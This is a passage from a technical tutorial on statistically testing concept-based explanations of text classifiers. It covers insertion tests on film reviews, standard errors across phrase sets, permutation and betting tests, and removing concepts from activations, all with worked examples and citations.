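A flip is easy to understand, and it's what matters when someone acts on the predicted class, but it is a crude measure of influence. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out that a change from 49% to 51% counts as a flip, while a change from 1% to 49%, which is 24 times as large, doesn't. In their own experiments, they inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions for language models and measured the effect with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of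 the absolute changes in all the class probabilities. With two classes, this is the same as the absolute shift.

The flip rate also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. A push of −2 logits flips only reviews that start between 0.50 and 0.88. If most scores are above 0.95 or below 0.05, even an influential concept may flip very few reviews. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem with a faithfulness score that counts a failure only when the prediction flips. When flips are rare, the score is close to perfect regardless of the explanation.

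Published flip rates may have different denominators. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) divides flips by attempts, as in the formula above. Prabhakaran and colleagues divide by the number of comments that the model labels toxic before the change, after it, or both. If a model labels 10 of 100 comments toxic and changing a name moves 4 of them out of that class, the flip rate is 4% but their measure is 40%. They found values of about 10% to 40%, depending on the cut-off for "toxic".

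Siegel and colleagues also use a correlation to measure whether an explanation gives more weight to insertions that have more effect. For the 2020 concepts, the correlation between ConceptSHAP and the size of the control-adjusted shift is about 0.38. With only four concepts, it would have to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so it provides almost no evidence either way. This test is more useful for a method that returns dozens of concepts.

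### Floors and ceilings

Prediction scores stop at 0 and 1, so the same push moves some reviews much further than others.

| Starting score | Score after a push of −2 logits | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | −0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

A pair of reviews at 0.95 and 0.05 has the same starting mean as a review at 0.5, but the same push shifts the pair by an average of only −0.14. Someone comparing two classifiers could therefore easily conclude that a concept matters less to the more confident one. Prabhakaran and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, where a name changed a comment's toxicity score less when the original score was higher, with a correlation of −0.48. One likely reason is a ceiling on the scores.

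The mean started at 0.516, so it could fall by at most 0.516 and rise by at most 0.484. Concept 1 produced 80% of the possible fall, and concept 4 produced 33% of the possible rise, so these limits don't explain why the negative concepts had larger effects in 2020.

The logit shift avoids the limits, but the experimenter has to calculate it for each review and then average the shifts. Converting the mean probabilities to logits instead gives the wrong answer. In the example, the pair's mean falls from 0.5 to 0.364, a change of −0.56 on the logit scale, though each review moved by −2. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the logit shifts of the 2020 experiment from its published means.

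A drawback of logits is that a few reviews with large shifts that make no practical difference can dominate the average. For example, a fall in score from 0.9999 to 0.999 is a shift of −2.3 logits. A score that the software has rounded to exactly 1 has an infinite logit, so it's best to take the logit directly from the network before it is converted to a probability. The logit shift is the better measure for claims about how the classifier weighs evidence, while claims about consequences are better supported by the shift in scores.

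### Chance in the reviews and chance in the phrases

Someone who repeated the experiment would draw different reviews and also different phrases. Both affect the result, and the second is easy to overlook. Suppose the shift for review i with phrase set k is an overall mean plus three deviations: one for the phrase set, one for the review, and a residual for that particular combination. If their standard deviations are σ_P, σ_R and σ_E, the variance of the mean shift is

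$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}$$

and the standard error is its square root. The table uses invented standard deviations of 0.10 for phrase sets, 0.20 for reviews and 0.20 for the residual.

| Phrase sets | Reviews | Scores after insertion | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 12,500 | 250,000 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.024 |

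With one phrase set, the 95% interval for a mean shift of −0.15 runs from about −0.35 to +0.05. A standard error that accounts only for variation across reviews would be 0.002, making the shift look far more precise than it is. Adding reviews hardly helps, because the error from the choice of phrases shrinks only as the number of phrase sets, K, grows. Testing twenty phrase sets on 500 reviews gives a far more precise estimate than testing one set on 12,500 reviews, and takes less computing.

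In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) derives a longer version of this formula for evaluations in which language models do the rating, with prompts and judging models in place of phrase sets. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. With data on people's preferences between chatbots, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error stayed the same size.

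The largest source of variance has to be found by measurement. In Messing's safety example, the choice of judging models accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Wording mattered much more in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which tested 1,000 complaints with 36 personas and two sets of rewrites from different models. Differences between the rewriting models accounted for 47.1% of the variance within complaints, compared with 0.04% for the overall effect of the personas. It is therefore worth running a small pilot with several phrase sets before the main test.

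The experimenter cannot estimate σ_P from one phrase set. With several, they can average the shifts within each set and within each review. The squared standard error is then roughly the variance of the K set averages divided by K, plus the variance of the N review averages divided by N. This counts the residual twice, so the standard error is slightly too large, which is safer than too small.

Researchers can also draw fresh phrases for every review. The differences between phrases then average out over 12,500 draws, and the standard error with the same invented figures is about 0.003, as long as the conclusion is limited to that pool of phrases. However, it is harder to notice when a few phrases cause most of the shift. Yeh and colleagues may have drawn phrases either way, so if these figures were realistic, their standard errors could be near 0.003 or near 0.10. Concept 1's shift of −0.413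 would be clear in both cases, but concept 3's shift of +0.078 would be within the range of chance if the standard error were near 0.10.

The control also needs several phrase sets. If the shift varies across control sets with a standard deviation of 0.05, using only one control set adds 0.05 of uncertainty to the adjusted shift, however many sets the concept has. Concept and control phrases should go into the same reviews, and the analysis should use the difference within each review, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends whenever two conditions share the same items. This removes the large differences between reviews that are unrelated to the insertion.

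Statistical software can lose that pairing without warning. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) corrects its own earlier draft, which left the term for individual questions out of the model and attributed the resulting discrepancy to a disagreement between two reasonable methods. A standard error close to the one for unpaired data is a useful sign that the pairing has been lost.

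None of this accounts for randomness in the search for the concept. TCAV learns concept vectors from examples of a concept and random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of these vectors was roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, so halving their standard deviation requires four times as many random examples. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), importance scores based on such vectors can also change substantially after small changes to the examples. A discovered concept has no labelled examples, but its search starts from random values, so an experimenter can repeat the search and the insertion test from several starts to see how much the result varies.

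### A test against random phrases

A randomisation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Its null hypothesis is that the concept's phrase set is no different from a set of random phrases. The experimenter draws M random sets of the same size and form, inserts each into the same reviews, and finds the mean score for each. The next step is to calculate how far each of the M + 1 means, including the concept's, lies from their overall average. If b of the random sets lie at least as far away as the concept's set,

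$$p=\frac{1+b}{M+1}$$

If 3 of 199 random sets produce a shift at least as extreme as the concept's, p is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. If the concept's mean combines 20 phrase sets, each of the M random means must also combine 20, because a mean of fewer sets would vary more. In a comparison with random directions, each direction counts once, however many phrase sets it supplies.

The 1 in the numerator stands for the concept's own set, which under the null hypothesis is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that omitting it raises the risk of a false success. If p is calculated as b/M with M = 20, and values up to and including 0.05 are accepted, that risk is 2/21, or 9.5%. Their larger example has 30,000 genes and 1,000 random permutations for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a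 p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) makes the same mistake in interpretability research, dividing the count by the number of permutations without adding 1 to either.

With 20 concept sets and 20 control sets, the experimenter can instead shuffle the labels among the 40 sets and use the same formula. The formula is exact if every shuffle produces a different grouping and none repeats the original, under conditions that *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out. Shuffling concept and control labels within each review would be a mistake, because that tests only whether two particular phrase sets have the same effect, and with 12,500 reviews almost any two sets will differ. With the invented standard deviations above, this test would find a significant difference between two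 sets of random phrases about 97% of the time.

Testing several concepts requires correcting the p-values, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of concepts, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. For four concepts with p-values of 0.005, 0.010, 0.020 and 0.030, the corrected values are 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 and 0.040. All four concepts pass at the 5% level, whereas only two would pass if every p-value were multiplied by four.

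A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, so the shift should always be reported next to it. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) keeps effect size and p-value separate for models that write free text. It samples many answers to the original input and many to the altered input, then compares the two sets.

### Testing a concept without inserting anything

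Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, leave the inputs unchanged and test whether a classifier's output is statistically related to a concept's score. Most of their experiments use images. If Ŷ is the output for one class, H the activations and Z_j = ⟨c_j, H⟩ the score for concept j, their null hypotheses for a whole population are

$$H_0^{\text{global}}:\ \hat Y\perp Z_j\qquad\qquad H_0^{\text{conditional}}:\ \hat Y\perp Z_j\mid Z_{-j}$$

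where ⊥ means "is independent of" and Z_−j stands for the scores of all the other concepts. For example, a "stick" score may help to predict the output for "dog" because dogs often carry sticks. It may add nothing for someone who already knows the scores for "tail" and "paws", in which case the global null hypothesis is false and the conditional one is true. A further version concerns a single input. Its null hypothesis is that fixing concept j at its observed value, along with some of the other concepts, leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged.

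They run these tests as a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. In the global test, each round takes two examples and compares the real pairings of output and concept score with the pairings after a swap of the two concept scores. If output and score are independent, the swap makes no systematic difference and the game is fair. Wealth changes according to

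$$W_t=W_{t-1}\,(1+v_t\kappa_t)$$

where v_t is the fraction staked and κ_t the payoff, both between −1 and 1. The experimenter rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of ever getting that far is at most α. A gambler who staked half each time and always won a payoff of 0.5 would gain 25% a round and pass 20 in round 14. The experimenter can stop at that point, which isn't permissible with an ordinary p-value, and concepts that reach the threshold sooner rank as more important.

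When testing several concepts, Teneggi and Sulam raise the threshold. With four concepts, the first needs a wealth of 80, the second 40, the third about 27 and the fourth 20. This limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the concepts that pass, whereas Holm's method limits the chance of any mistake.

Rejecting the global null hypothesis is weak evidence of influence because, as with completeness, a concept score can be predictive even if the classifier doesn't use the concept. Teneggi and Sulam point out that this can happen when a linear classifier's weights are orthogonal to the concept vector, so moving along the vector doesn't change the output. The insertion test at least changes the text and measures how the classifier's output shifts.

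The conditional test has the opposite weakness, since a concept may fail it because a near duplicate contains the same information. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) addresses this in a network for genetics by grouping similar units of a layer into clusters. The procedure tests the whole layer first, then tests smaller clusters only within those that pass. In a layer of 100 units, a cluster of 50 needs a p-value of 0.025 or less, and a single unit needs 0.0005 or less. When the tests use activations, however, the null hypothesis concerns the measured outcome, not the network's prediction. A rejection then shows where useful information is. Finding the units the network relies on requires tests based on relevance scores.

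### What to report

A paper that uses the insertion test should give:

- the number of reviews, phrase sets and phrases per set, for the concept and the control, and whether each review had its own draw
- the mean score before insertion, with the control and with the concept
- the control-adjusted shift, with a standard error that includes the variation between phrase sets
- the mean absolute shift for the concept and for the control
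- all these shifts again for reviews that started above 0.5 and for those that started below it
- the number of reviews that changed class in each direction
- the mean logit shift, and what the software did with scores of exactly 0 or 1
- the p-value, the null hypothesis in words, the number of random sets, and the correction for the total number of concepts tested, including any the paper leaves out
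- the number of times the researchers ran the concept search, and how much the results differed
- a file with every individual score, which for four concepts and one control, with 20 phrase sets each on 500 reviews, is only 50,500 numbers

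## What a shift shows about decisions on ordinary text

Suppose that in an insertion test, the concept's phrases lower the score far more than equally harsh phrases about other subjects, the result holds across many phrase sets, and readers predicted its direction in advance. The experimenter can then claim only that text matching the concept can lower this classifier's score, for reviews like those in the test and at the doses and positions tested. Most people who want an explanation are instead asking whether the classifier relies on the concept when it scores unaltered reviews.

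*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearl's causal ladder to separate interpretability claims. The lowest rung is correlation, for example between a concept's score and the classifier's output. The middle rung is the effect of an intervention, and the top rung is the counterfactual, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on the rung above. In the paper's main example, a researcher edits a language model's activations and the model starts to refuse requests. This shows that the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

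An insertion test is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence of influence than completeness, which is a correlation. But the experimenter intervenes on the text and has to infer what happened to the concept. Even editing the activations directly would not be enough to show how the model uses the concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) separates three findings: the edit changes the answer, later layers respond to the edit, and later layers use the edited value in the way the researcher proposed. In one of its experiments, the researchers add a vector at one layer and subtract it again at a later one. This shows that the added vector still matters at the later layer, but not how the layers in between use it. An insertion test shows only the first of the three findings, that the answer changes.

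### Sufficient but rarely involved

Nejadgholi and colleagues call a concept globally sufficient for a label if the label occurs whenever the concept does, and globally necessary if the concept occurs whenever the label does. Insertion can test for sufficiency, but a concept can be sufficient and still play almost no part in predictions on ordinary text.

A hypothetical classifier rates a review positive if it contains concept A or concept B, and negative otherwise. Concept A, a reviewer's report of seeing the film again, occurs in 1% of reviews. Concept B, ordinary praise, occurs in half of them. If the two occur independently, the classifier rates 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5% of reviews positive. Inserting A into every review makes them all positive, a rise of 49.5 percentage points. Removing A wherever it occurs leaves 50% positive, a fall of 0.5 percentage points.

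| Change in the share of positive predictions | Concept A, in 1% of reviews | Concept B, in 50% of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Insert the concept into every review | +0.495 | +0.495 |
| Remove it from every review | −0.005 | −0.495 |
| Remove it, counting only reviews that contained it | −0.50 | −0.99 |

The insertion test gives the same result for A and B, although removing B would change 99 times as many predictions as removing A. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for hypotheses that can't be distinguished by a given kind of evidence. If the only evidence comes from inserting phrases, "the classifier mostly uses A" and "the classifier mostly uses B" are in the same class.

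The reason is easy to write down. Let p be the share of reviews that contain the concept, u the average change from adding it to a review that lacks it, and t the average change from removing it from a review that has it. If the classifier responds only to whether the concept is present,

$$\text{insertion shift}=(1-p)\,u\qquad\qquad\text{removal shift}=p\,t$$

For A, these are 0.99 × 0.5 and 0.01 × (−0.5). Insertion gives weight to the reviews that lack the concept, so the shift is larger for rarer concepts.

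The last two rows of the table correspond to a distinction that Le Bail and colleagues take from causal inference. The average treatment effect covers the whole population, while the average treatment effect on the treated covers only the cases where the feature is present. Removing A has a large effect on the few reviews that contain it, so A explains those predictions well but explains the classifier's overall behaviour poorly.

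An experimenter can get some of this information without removing anything, by counting how many unaltered reviews contain a window that matches the concept above the threshold β. Removing a concept can't change the prediction for a review without it, so this count is an upper limit on how many predictions the concept affects in ordinary use. The strength of the matches also matters, because the 2020 test added five windows from among the closest 500, while an ordinary review that contains the concept might have one weaker match.

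The word "sufficient" also has a strong and a weak sense. Researchers often check an explanation by deleting other parts of a text and seeing whether the prediction stays the same. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that this test is strictly weaker than requiring the same prediction for every input that contains the explanation. For example, an explanation consisting of the whole text always passes the deletion test, because nothing is left to delete. Insertion is closer to the stronger requirement because it puts the phrases into thousands of different reviews, but a large average shift doesn't show that every review would get the same prediction. In the 2020 experiment, inserting strong praise raised the mean to only 0.678, so it was far from guaranteeing a confident positive prediction.

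People can easily misread an explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a set of highlighted words can mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that the words are enough to support it. They prove that measures designed for these two meanings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

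Their case study is about the notices American lenders must send to people they turn down for credit, stating the principal reasons. Adding a bankruptcy to almost any application would probably hurt it, but a lender couldn't give bankruptcy as the reason for rejecting someone who has never been bankrupt. The claim that harsh criticism drives this classifier's negative predictions is similarly about reasons, so it requires evidence that the reviews rated negative contain harsh criticism and that their scores depend on it.

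### Effects that cancel out

A concept can also be essential to ordinary predictions yet produce no mean shift. Suppose a classifier rates a review positive if it contains exactly one of two concepts (an exclusive-or rule). Each concept occurs independently in half of the reviews, so the four possible combinations are equally common.

| Contains A | Contains B | Prediction before | Prediction after inserting A |
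|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Negative | Positive |
| No | Yes | Positive | Negative |
| Yes | No | Positive | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | Negative | Negative |

Half of the reviews are classified as positive before the insertion and half afterwards, so the mean shift is zero. But the insertion flips the classification of every review that lacked A, which is half of them. The flip rate and the mean absolute shift are both 0.5, so either would reveal the effect. Splitting the reviews by whether they contain B would also explain it, because inserting A raises the positive rate by 0.5 where B is absent and lowers it by 0.5 where B is present.

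The mean can also mislead if the balance is slightly off. When B occurs in a share b of the reviews, inserting A changes the positive rate by 0.5 − b. The shift would be +0.1 in a collection where 40% of the reviews contain B, and −0.1 where 60% do. Two experimenters could therefore measure the same classifier correctly and still disagree about whether A counts as praise or criticism.

The coin-flip model of Yeh and colleagues follows the same rule. They use it to argue for completeness over TCAV, because TCAV assumes that small steps towards a concept have a consistent effect on the output. The mean shift in their own insertion test has much the same weakness. ConceptSHAP would divide the credit equally between A and B, but judging by the mean shifts, neither concept would appear to have any effect.

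A real sentiment classifier is unlikely to contain an exact exclusive-or, but negation works somewhat like one. "Not" turns praise into criticism and criticism into faint praise. It is also the most frequent word in the windows for concept 2, the indirect criticism. A fragment added after a review's final full stop doesn't negate anything the reviewer wrote, so the insertion test can't measure this use of the word. More generally, the test shows how the classifier responds to a concept added after the review, which may differ from how it responds when the concept is mixed in with the reviewer's other words.

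### Large shifts and large shares

The 2020 results contain a disagreement about which concepts are important. The size of the shift, with or without adjustment for the control, puts the concepts in the order 1, 4, 2, 3. ConceptSHAP puts them in the order 2, 1, 3, 4. The differences between their ranks are 1, 2, 1 and 2, and the squares of these add up to 10, so Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 10}{4\,(4^2-1)}=0$$

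On this evidence, knowing how far a concept's phrases moved the score does not help predict its share of completeness. But four concepts are too few to show whether the two measures are related more generally, and the same caveat applies to the correlation of 0.38 between the values themselves.

The shift and ConceptSHAP could also disagree and both be correct. In an invented set of 1,000 negative reviews, 300 contain only blunt criticism, 500 only indirect criticism, 100 both and 100 neither. Suppose a match with either concept is enough to identify a review as negative. Blunt criticism alone identifies 400 reviews and adds 300 to those identified by indirect criticism, so its Shapley share is the average, 350. Indirect criticism alone identifies 600 and adds 500, so its share is 550. A blunt phrase may still move the score much further each time it appears. The shift measures the size of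 that movement, while ConceptSHAP also reflects how often the concept occurs and whether other concepts carry the same information.

Yeh and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation but don't test it. Concept 2 may be better at detecting weakly negative text, which concept 1 may have trouble explaining, and so it may add more to completeness.

An experimenter could test this hypothesis by having readers who haven't seen the concept scores rate how negative each negative review is. The experimenter would then measure how many labels the concept scores recover with and without concept 2, separately for weakly and strongly negative reviews, retraining the small network g each time. If the hypothesis is right, leaving out concept 2 should mainly hurt recovery for weakly negative reviews in which concept 1 has no good match. If recovery falls just as much for strongly negative reviews, the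 hypothesis is wrong.

Another possible explanation is that concept 2 detects explicit ratings, such as the 1s and 2s among its frequent words. Yeh and colleagues describe such scores as very negative, which fits poorly with the idea that the concept detects weak negativity. A stated rating is an excellent clue to a review's label, even if adding a fragment containing "2" to another review has little effect. To test this, the experimenter could delete explicit ratings from the reviews and recalculate ConceptSHAP. If concept 2 then scored lower than concept 1, ratings would be the better explanation.

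### Phrases chosen with the classifier's help

Inserting the retrieved phrases will probably shift the output at least a little, because the search fits the concept vectors to the classifier's own upper part and the experimenter picks phrases by the classifier's activations. Even phrases retrieved for a random direction may shift the score if the layer is close enough to the output.

The classifier's activations are the right place to look because the explanation is supposed to describe this classifier. But the test doesn't provide the independent confirmation that a second laboratory or data set could. A shift in some direction is weak evidence for the concepts, and the size of the shift relative to good controls matters most.

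The insertion test also adds information that the search doesn't contain. The small network g has 500 hidden units and can combine concept scores in complicated ways, so a concept could help g recover labels even if its phrases have no consistent effect of their own, as in the exclusive-or example. A concept could also be predictive without the classifier using it. The insertion test leaves g out and runs the intact classifier on actual words. It could show no shift or a shift in the wrong direction, and completeness can't rule out either result.

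A shift can go in the wrong direction, because a classifier's associations can contradict the plain meaning of words. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained a simple sentiment classifier for each of five categories of Amazon products and found that "problems" could predict a positive review. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a negative one, because customers tend to mention fit when a product doesn't fit and take it for granted when it does. These associations also held on new reviews, so the classifiers had learned real patterns in how customers write.

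A reader might correctly label a concept "reports of problems" but wrongly predict that its phrases will lower the score of a classifier like these, when they actually raise it. The reader can correct this assumption by looking at how the words occur in ordinary reviews. Qu and colleagues found that people understood a puzzling association best when they saw the proportion of positive and negative reviews containing the word, together with examples or common phrases. For "minutes", the common phrases included "5 minutes to install" in positive reviews and "broke within minutes" in negative ones.

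An experimenter can reduce the circularity by obtaining phrases without using the classifier. People who know only a concept's name could write new phrases for it, which the experimenter could also insert. A similar shift from these phrases would be much better evidence that the name describes what the classifier responds to. Retrieving phrases from held-out reviews doesn't reduce the circularity, because the experimenter still uses the same classifier to choose them.

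### Reviews that nobody would write

If one trained model receives two inputs that differ only in an edit, the edit caused any difference in output. The model might have responded differently if it had been trained on inputs like the edited one, but then it would have been a different model. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses this reasoning to reject the usual version of the objection to off-distribution input, such as a review that ends in broken fragments. According to that objection, nobody can tell whether the score changed because of the phrases' content or because the input was strange. The paper studies tests that remove words, but its reasoning also applies to tests that add them.

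Hase and colleagues' own objection is about how people interpret the result. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the model's output may depend heavily on its random starting values and on settings its designers chose for other reasons. Hase and colleagues imagine a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a blank marker. No training example contained that marker, so the classifier's response to it is largely accidental, and every importance score depends on that response.

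Hase and colleagues then measured the effect of familiarity. For each of six data sets, they trained ten BERT models in the usual way and ten more with extra copies of the texts in which most words were hidden. The extra training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but it changed the measured quality of explanations considerably. On SNLI, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another, a random search for the most informative words found subsets that preserved all of an ordinary model's confidence. For models trained on incomplete texts, even the best subsets reduced confidence by about 15 percentage points. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push a model's confidence to an extreme.

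Insertion is less drastic than deleting most of a text, since the whole review is still there and the phrases come from real reviews. The size of the problem in an insertion test is therefore an open question. One way to investigate it is to train several classifiers that differ only in their random starting values, then insert the same phrases into the same reviews for each. If the classifiers agree on the unaltered reviews but their shifts differ widely, the shifts depend partly on those starting values.

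Another way is to train a classifier on some reviews with fragments added, so that such inputs are no longer unusual. The fragments would have to be neutral and appear in varying positions. If they always came at the end and never affected the label, the classifier could learn to ignore the ends of reviews, and the test would show no effect for any concept. The retrained classifier would also be a different model from the one the experimenter wanted to explain.

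Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* that short, meaningless sequences of words could reverse most of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions. Ordinary reviews practically never contain such sequences, so they can't explain ordinary predictions, however large their effect. They are a more extreme version of concept A in the first example, with a frequency close to zero instead of 1%. Retrieved phrases are less suspect, because reviewers wrote them and nobody optimised them to change the score. Still, odd inputs can sometimes reveal what a model learned from normal ones. In a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Wallace and colleagues traced much of the effect to biases in the training data.

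If inserting a phrase changes the classifier's output, that is causal evidence about the trained model. Such evidence is useful to someone worried that sellers will add flattering fragments to fake reviews, who needs to know how the classifier responds to such text even if honest reviewers never write it. The difficulty arises only when the experimenter uses results from altered reviews to draw conclusions about unaltered ones.

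Drawing conclusions about ordinary text from altered text is even harder with large language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on the explanations these models give for their own answers, argues that tests based on altered inputs are unreliable for them. Unnatural text may cause behaviour unrelated to the task, such as a refusal to answer. Text written by another language model may contain hidden patterns that the tested model responds to, and the tested model may also be biased toward text it generated itself.

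The paper also argues that a model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the input. A model that recognises the famous film in a review might draw on the film's reputation, and added phrases would then shift its score less than they would for an obscure film. An experimenter could check this by comparing the shifts for well-known and little-known films.

### Associated with a label, but read in context

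A classifier may associate a concept with a label without the concept overriding everything else, even when the concept is common and the inputs are natural. A simple insertion can make the association look more decisive than it is. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) describe, in effect, a small insertion test of a toxicity classifier. The sentence "I saw these people." has a toxicity score of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raises it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." leaves it at 0.01.

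The classifier clearly responds to negative sentiment, but the original sentence has almost no content, so nothing in the context offsets the added words. The positive addition also could hardly lower a score that was already 0.01. It might have lowered the score of a hostile comment considerably, so the lack of change doesn't show that the classifier ignores praise.

Nejadgholi and colleagues (2023) tested how much context matters to abusive-language classifiers by using sentences in which the concept is always present but the correct label varies. One set of 140 sentences described protected groups in very negative terms. Another 140 contained similar language but condemned it, for example by telling someone to stop calling a group disgusting. A classifier that relies on the concept alone will give both sets high scores, while one that also uses context will score the second set lower.

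They measured accuracy at every possible decision threshold from 0 to 1, took the area under that curve, and subtracted it from 1. A classifier that gave the same scores to abusive and harmless sentences would be right half the time at every threshold, so its result would be 0.5. A perfect classifier that gave only scores of 0 and 1 would get 0. They repeated the test with sentences that expressed disgust, anger, sadness or fear about unprotected groups such as doctors and teachers.

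| Classifier | Protected groups | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

All three classifiers did badly on sentences about protected groups, and TweetEval did no better than a classifier that couldn't tell condemnation from abuse. Moving towards disgust in Jigsaw's activation space raised the abuse score for 98% of inputs on average, so the classifier associates disgust with abuse. But the effect was not significantly larger than for random concepts, and Jigsaw separated abusive from harmless expressions of disgust well. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw is sensitive to the concept but interprets it in context. Moving towards disgust raised TweetEval's abuse score just as consistently and by a larger amount,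 but TweetEval was much worse at separating abusive from harmless expressions, which suggests that it relies too heavily on the concept.

The tests used only 80 sentences per emotion, made from ten templates, and Nejadgholi and colleagues warn that their measures are suitable for comparing classifiers but not for judging one by itself. Jigsaw's weaker results for anger and fear are a reason not to describe it as good at using context in general.

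The same approach would work for film reviews without inserting anything. The experimenter would collect positive and negative reviews that all contain strong matches for blunt criticism. Positive ones are rarer, but a reviewer might say that the worst thing about a film is that it ends, or call the villain awful as a compliment to the actor. If the classifier rates nearly all of these reviews negative, blunt criticism overrides the context in text that people wrote themselves. If it separates the positive reviews from the negative ones well, a large insertion shift shows only that five concentrated fragments can outweigh a review, and the classifier's ordinary decisions depend on more than the concept.

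## Checking the result by removing or rewriting concepts

An insertion test adds a concept to reviews that mostly lack it, so even a concept that rarely affects ordinary predictions can produce a large shift. To measure how much the classifier relies on a concept where it already occurs, the experimenter has to remove it, either from the classifier's activations or from the text by rewriting it.

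### Setting a concept's score to zero

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, removed concepts inside a surrogate like the one Yeh and colleagues use to measure completeness. From the concept scores v(x), the small network g and the classifier's upper part h produce a prediction. To remove concept i, the researchers set its score to zero, which gives v₋ᵢ(x), and recompute the prediction. Averaged over N reviews, the effect is

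$$E_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big|\,h(g(v(x)))-h(g(v_{-i}(x)))\,\big|$$

Zhao and colleagues' discovery method, HI-Concept, trains its concepts to make this kind of effect large. The table compares it with the 2020 method on IMDB reviews, with ten concepts each. "Recovered" is the share of the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

| Model | Recovered, 2020 method | Average effect, 2020 method | Recovered, HI-Concept | Average effect, HI-Concept |
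|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 84.4% | 0.031 | 88.8% | 0.150 |
| BERT | 95.8% | 0.050 | 93.0% | 0.099 |
| Llama-7B | 18.8% | 0.005 | 87.9% | 0.042 |

HI-Concept has an advantage because its training rewards nearly the same quantity that the researchers then measured. The averages also hide differences between concepts. For BERT on AG-News, a collection of news articles on four topics, the 2020 method's average was less than half of HI-Concept's (0.025 against 0.058), but the strongest concept from each method had about the same effect (0.134 against 0.130). Someone checking a particular concept needs that concept's effect, because the average over ten concepts could be far from it.

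The effects are also measured on the surrogate, which may be a poor copy of the model. The 0.005 for Llama-7B is almost worthless as evidence about Llama, because the surrogate reproduced less than a fifth of its predictions. A poor surrogate can also exaggerate effects. For BERT on AG-News, Zhao and colleagues tested a variant without the training term that keeps the surrogate's predictions close to BERT's. The surrogate then recovered 68% of the predictions, down from 99.9%, but removing a concept changed that share by an average of 17.4 percentage points, up from 10.5.

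A human study provides some independent support for HI-Concept. People guessed which topic a model would assign to each of 100 news articles, first without help and then with highlighted words and keywords from one of the methods. They were right 72.5% of the time without help, 80.5% with HI-Concept and 68.5% with the 2020 method. Seeing the articles twice may have improved the second guesses, but that applies to both methods.

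Zhao and colleagues also report an "insertion study", which, unlike the insertion test, adds no text. They set every concept score except the most important one to zero, restore the others one at a time, and count how many predictions the surrogate recovers. They did this for news topics, not film reviews. In their view, a gradual rise shows that each concept matters, and they report that only HI-Concept produced one consistently. With the language model T5, however, the rise was abrupt: the surrogate recovered no predictions with up to five of HI-Concept's concepts, 50% with six and 99% with seven. The study shows how information is spread across concept scores, not how a classifier responds to added phrases.

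### Removing a concept from the activations

An experimenter can do without the surrogate by editing the classifier's own activations. Li and colleagues derive the smallest edit that brings the match with a concept to zero. For an activation a and a unit concept vector c, it is

$$a'=a-\langle a,c\rangle\,c$$

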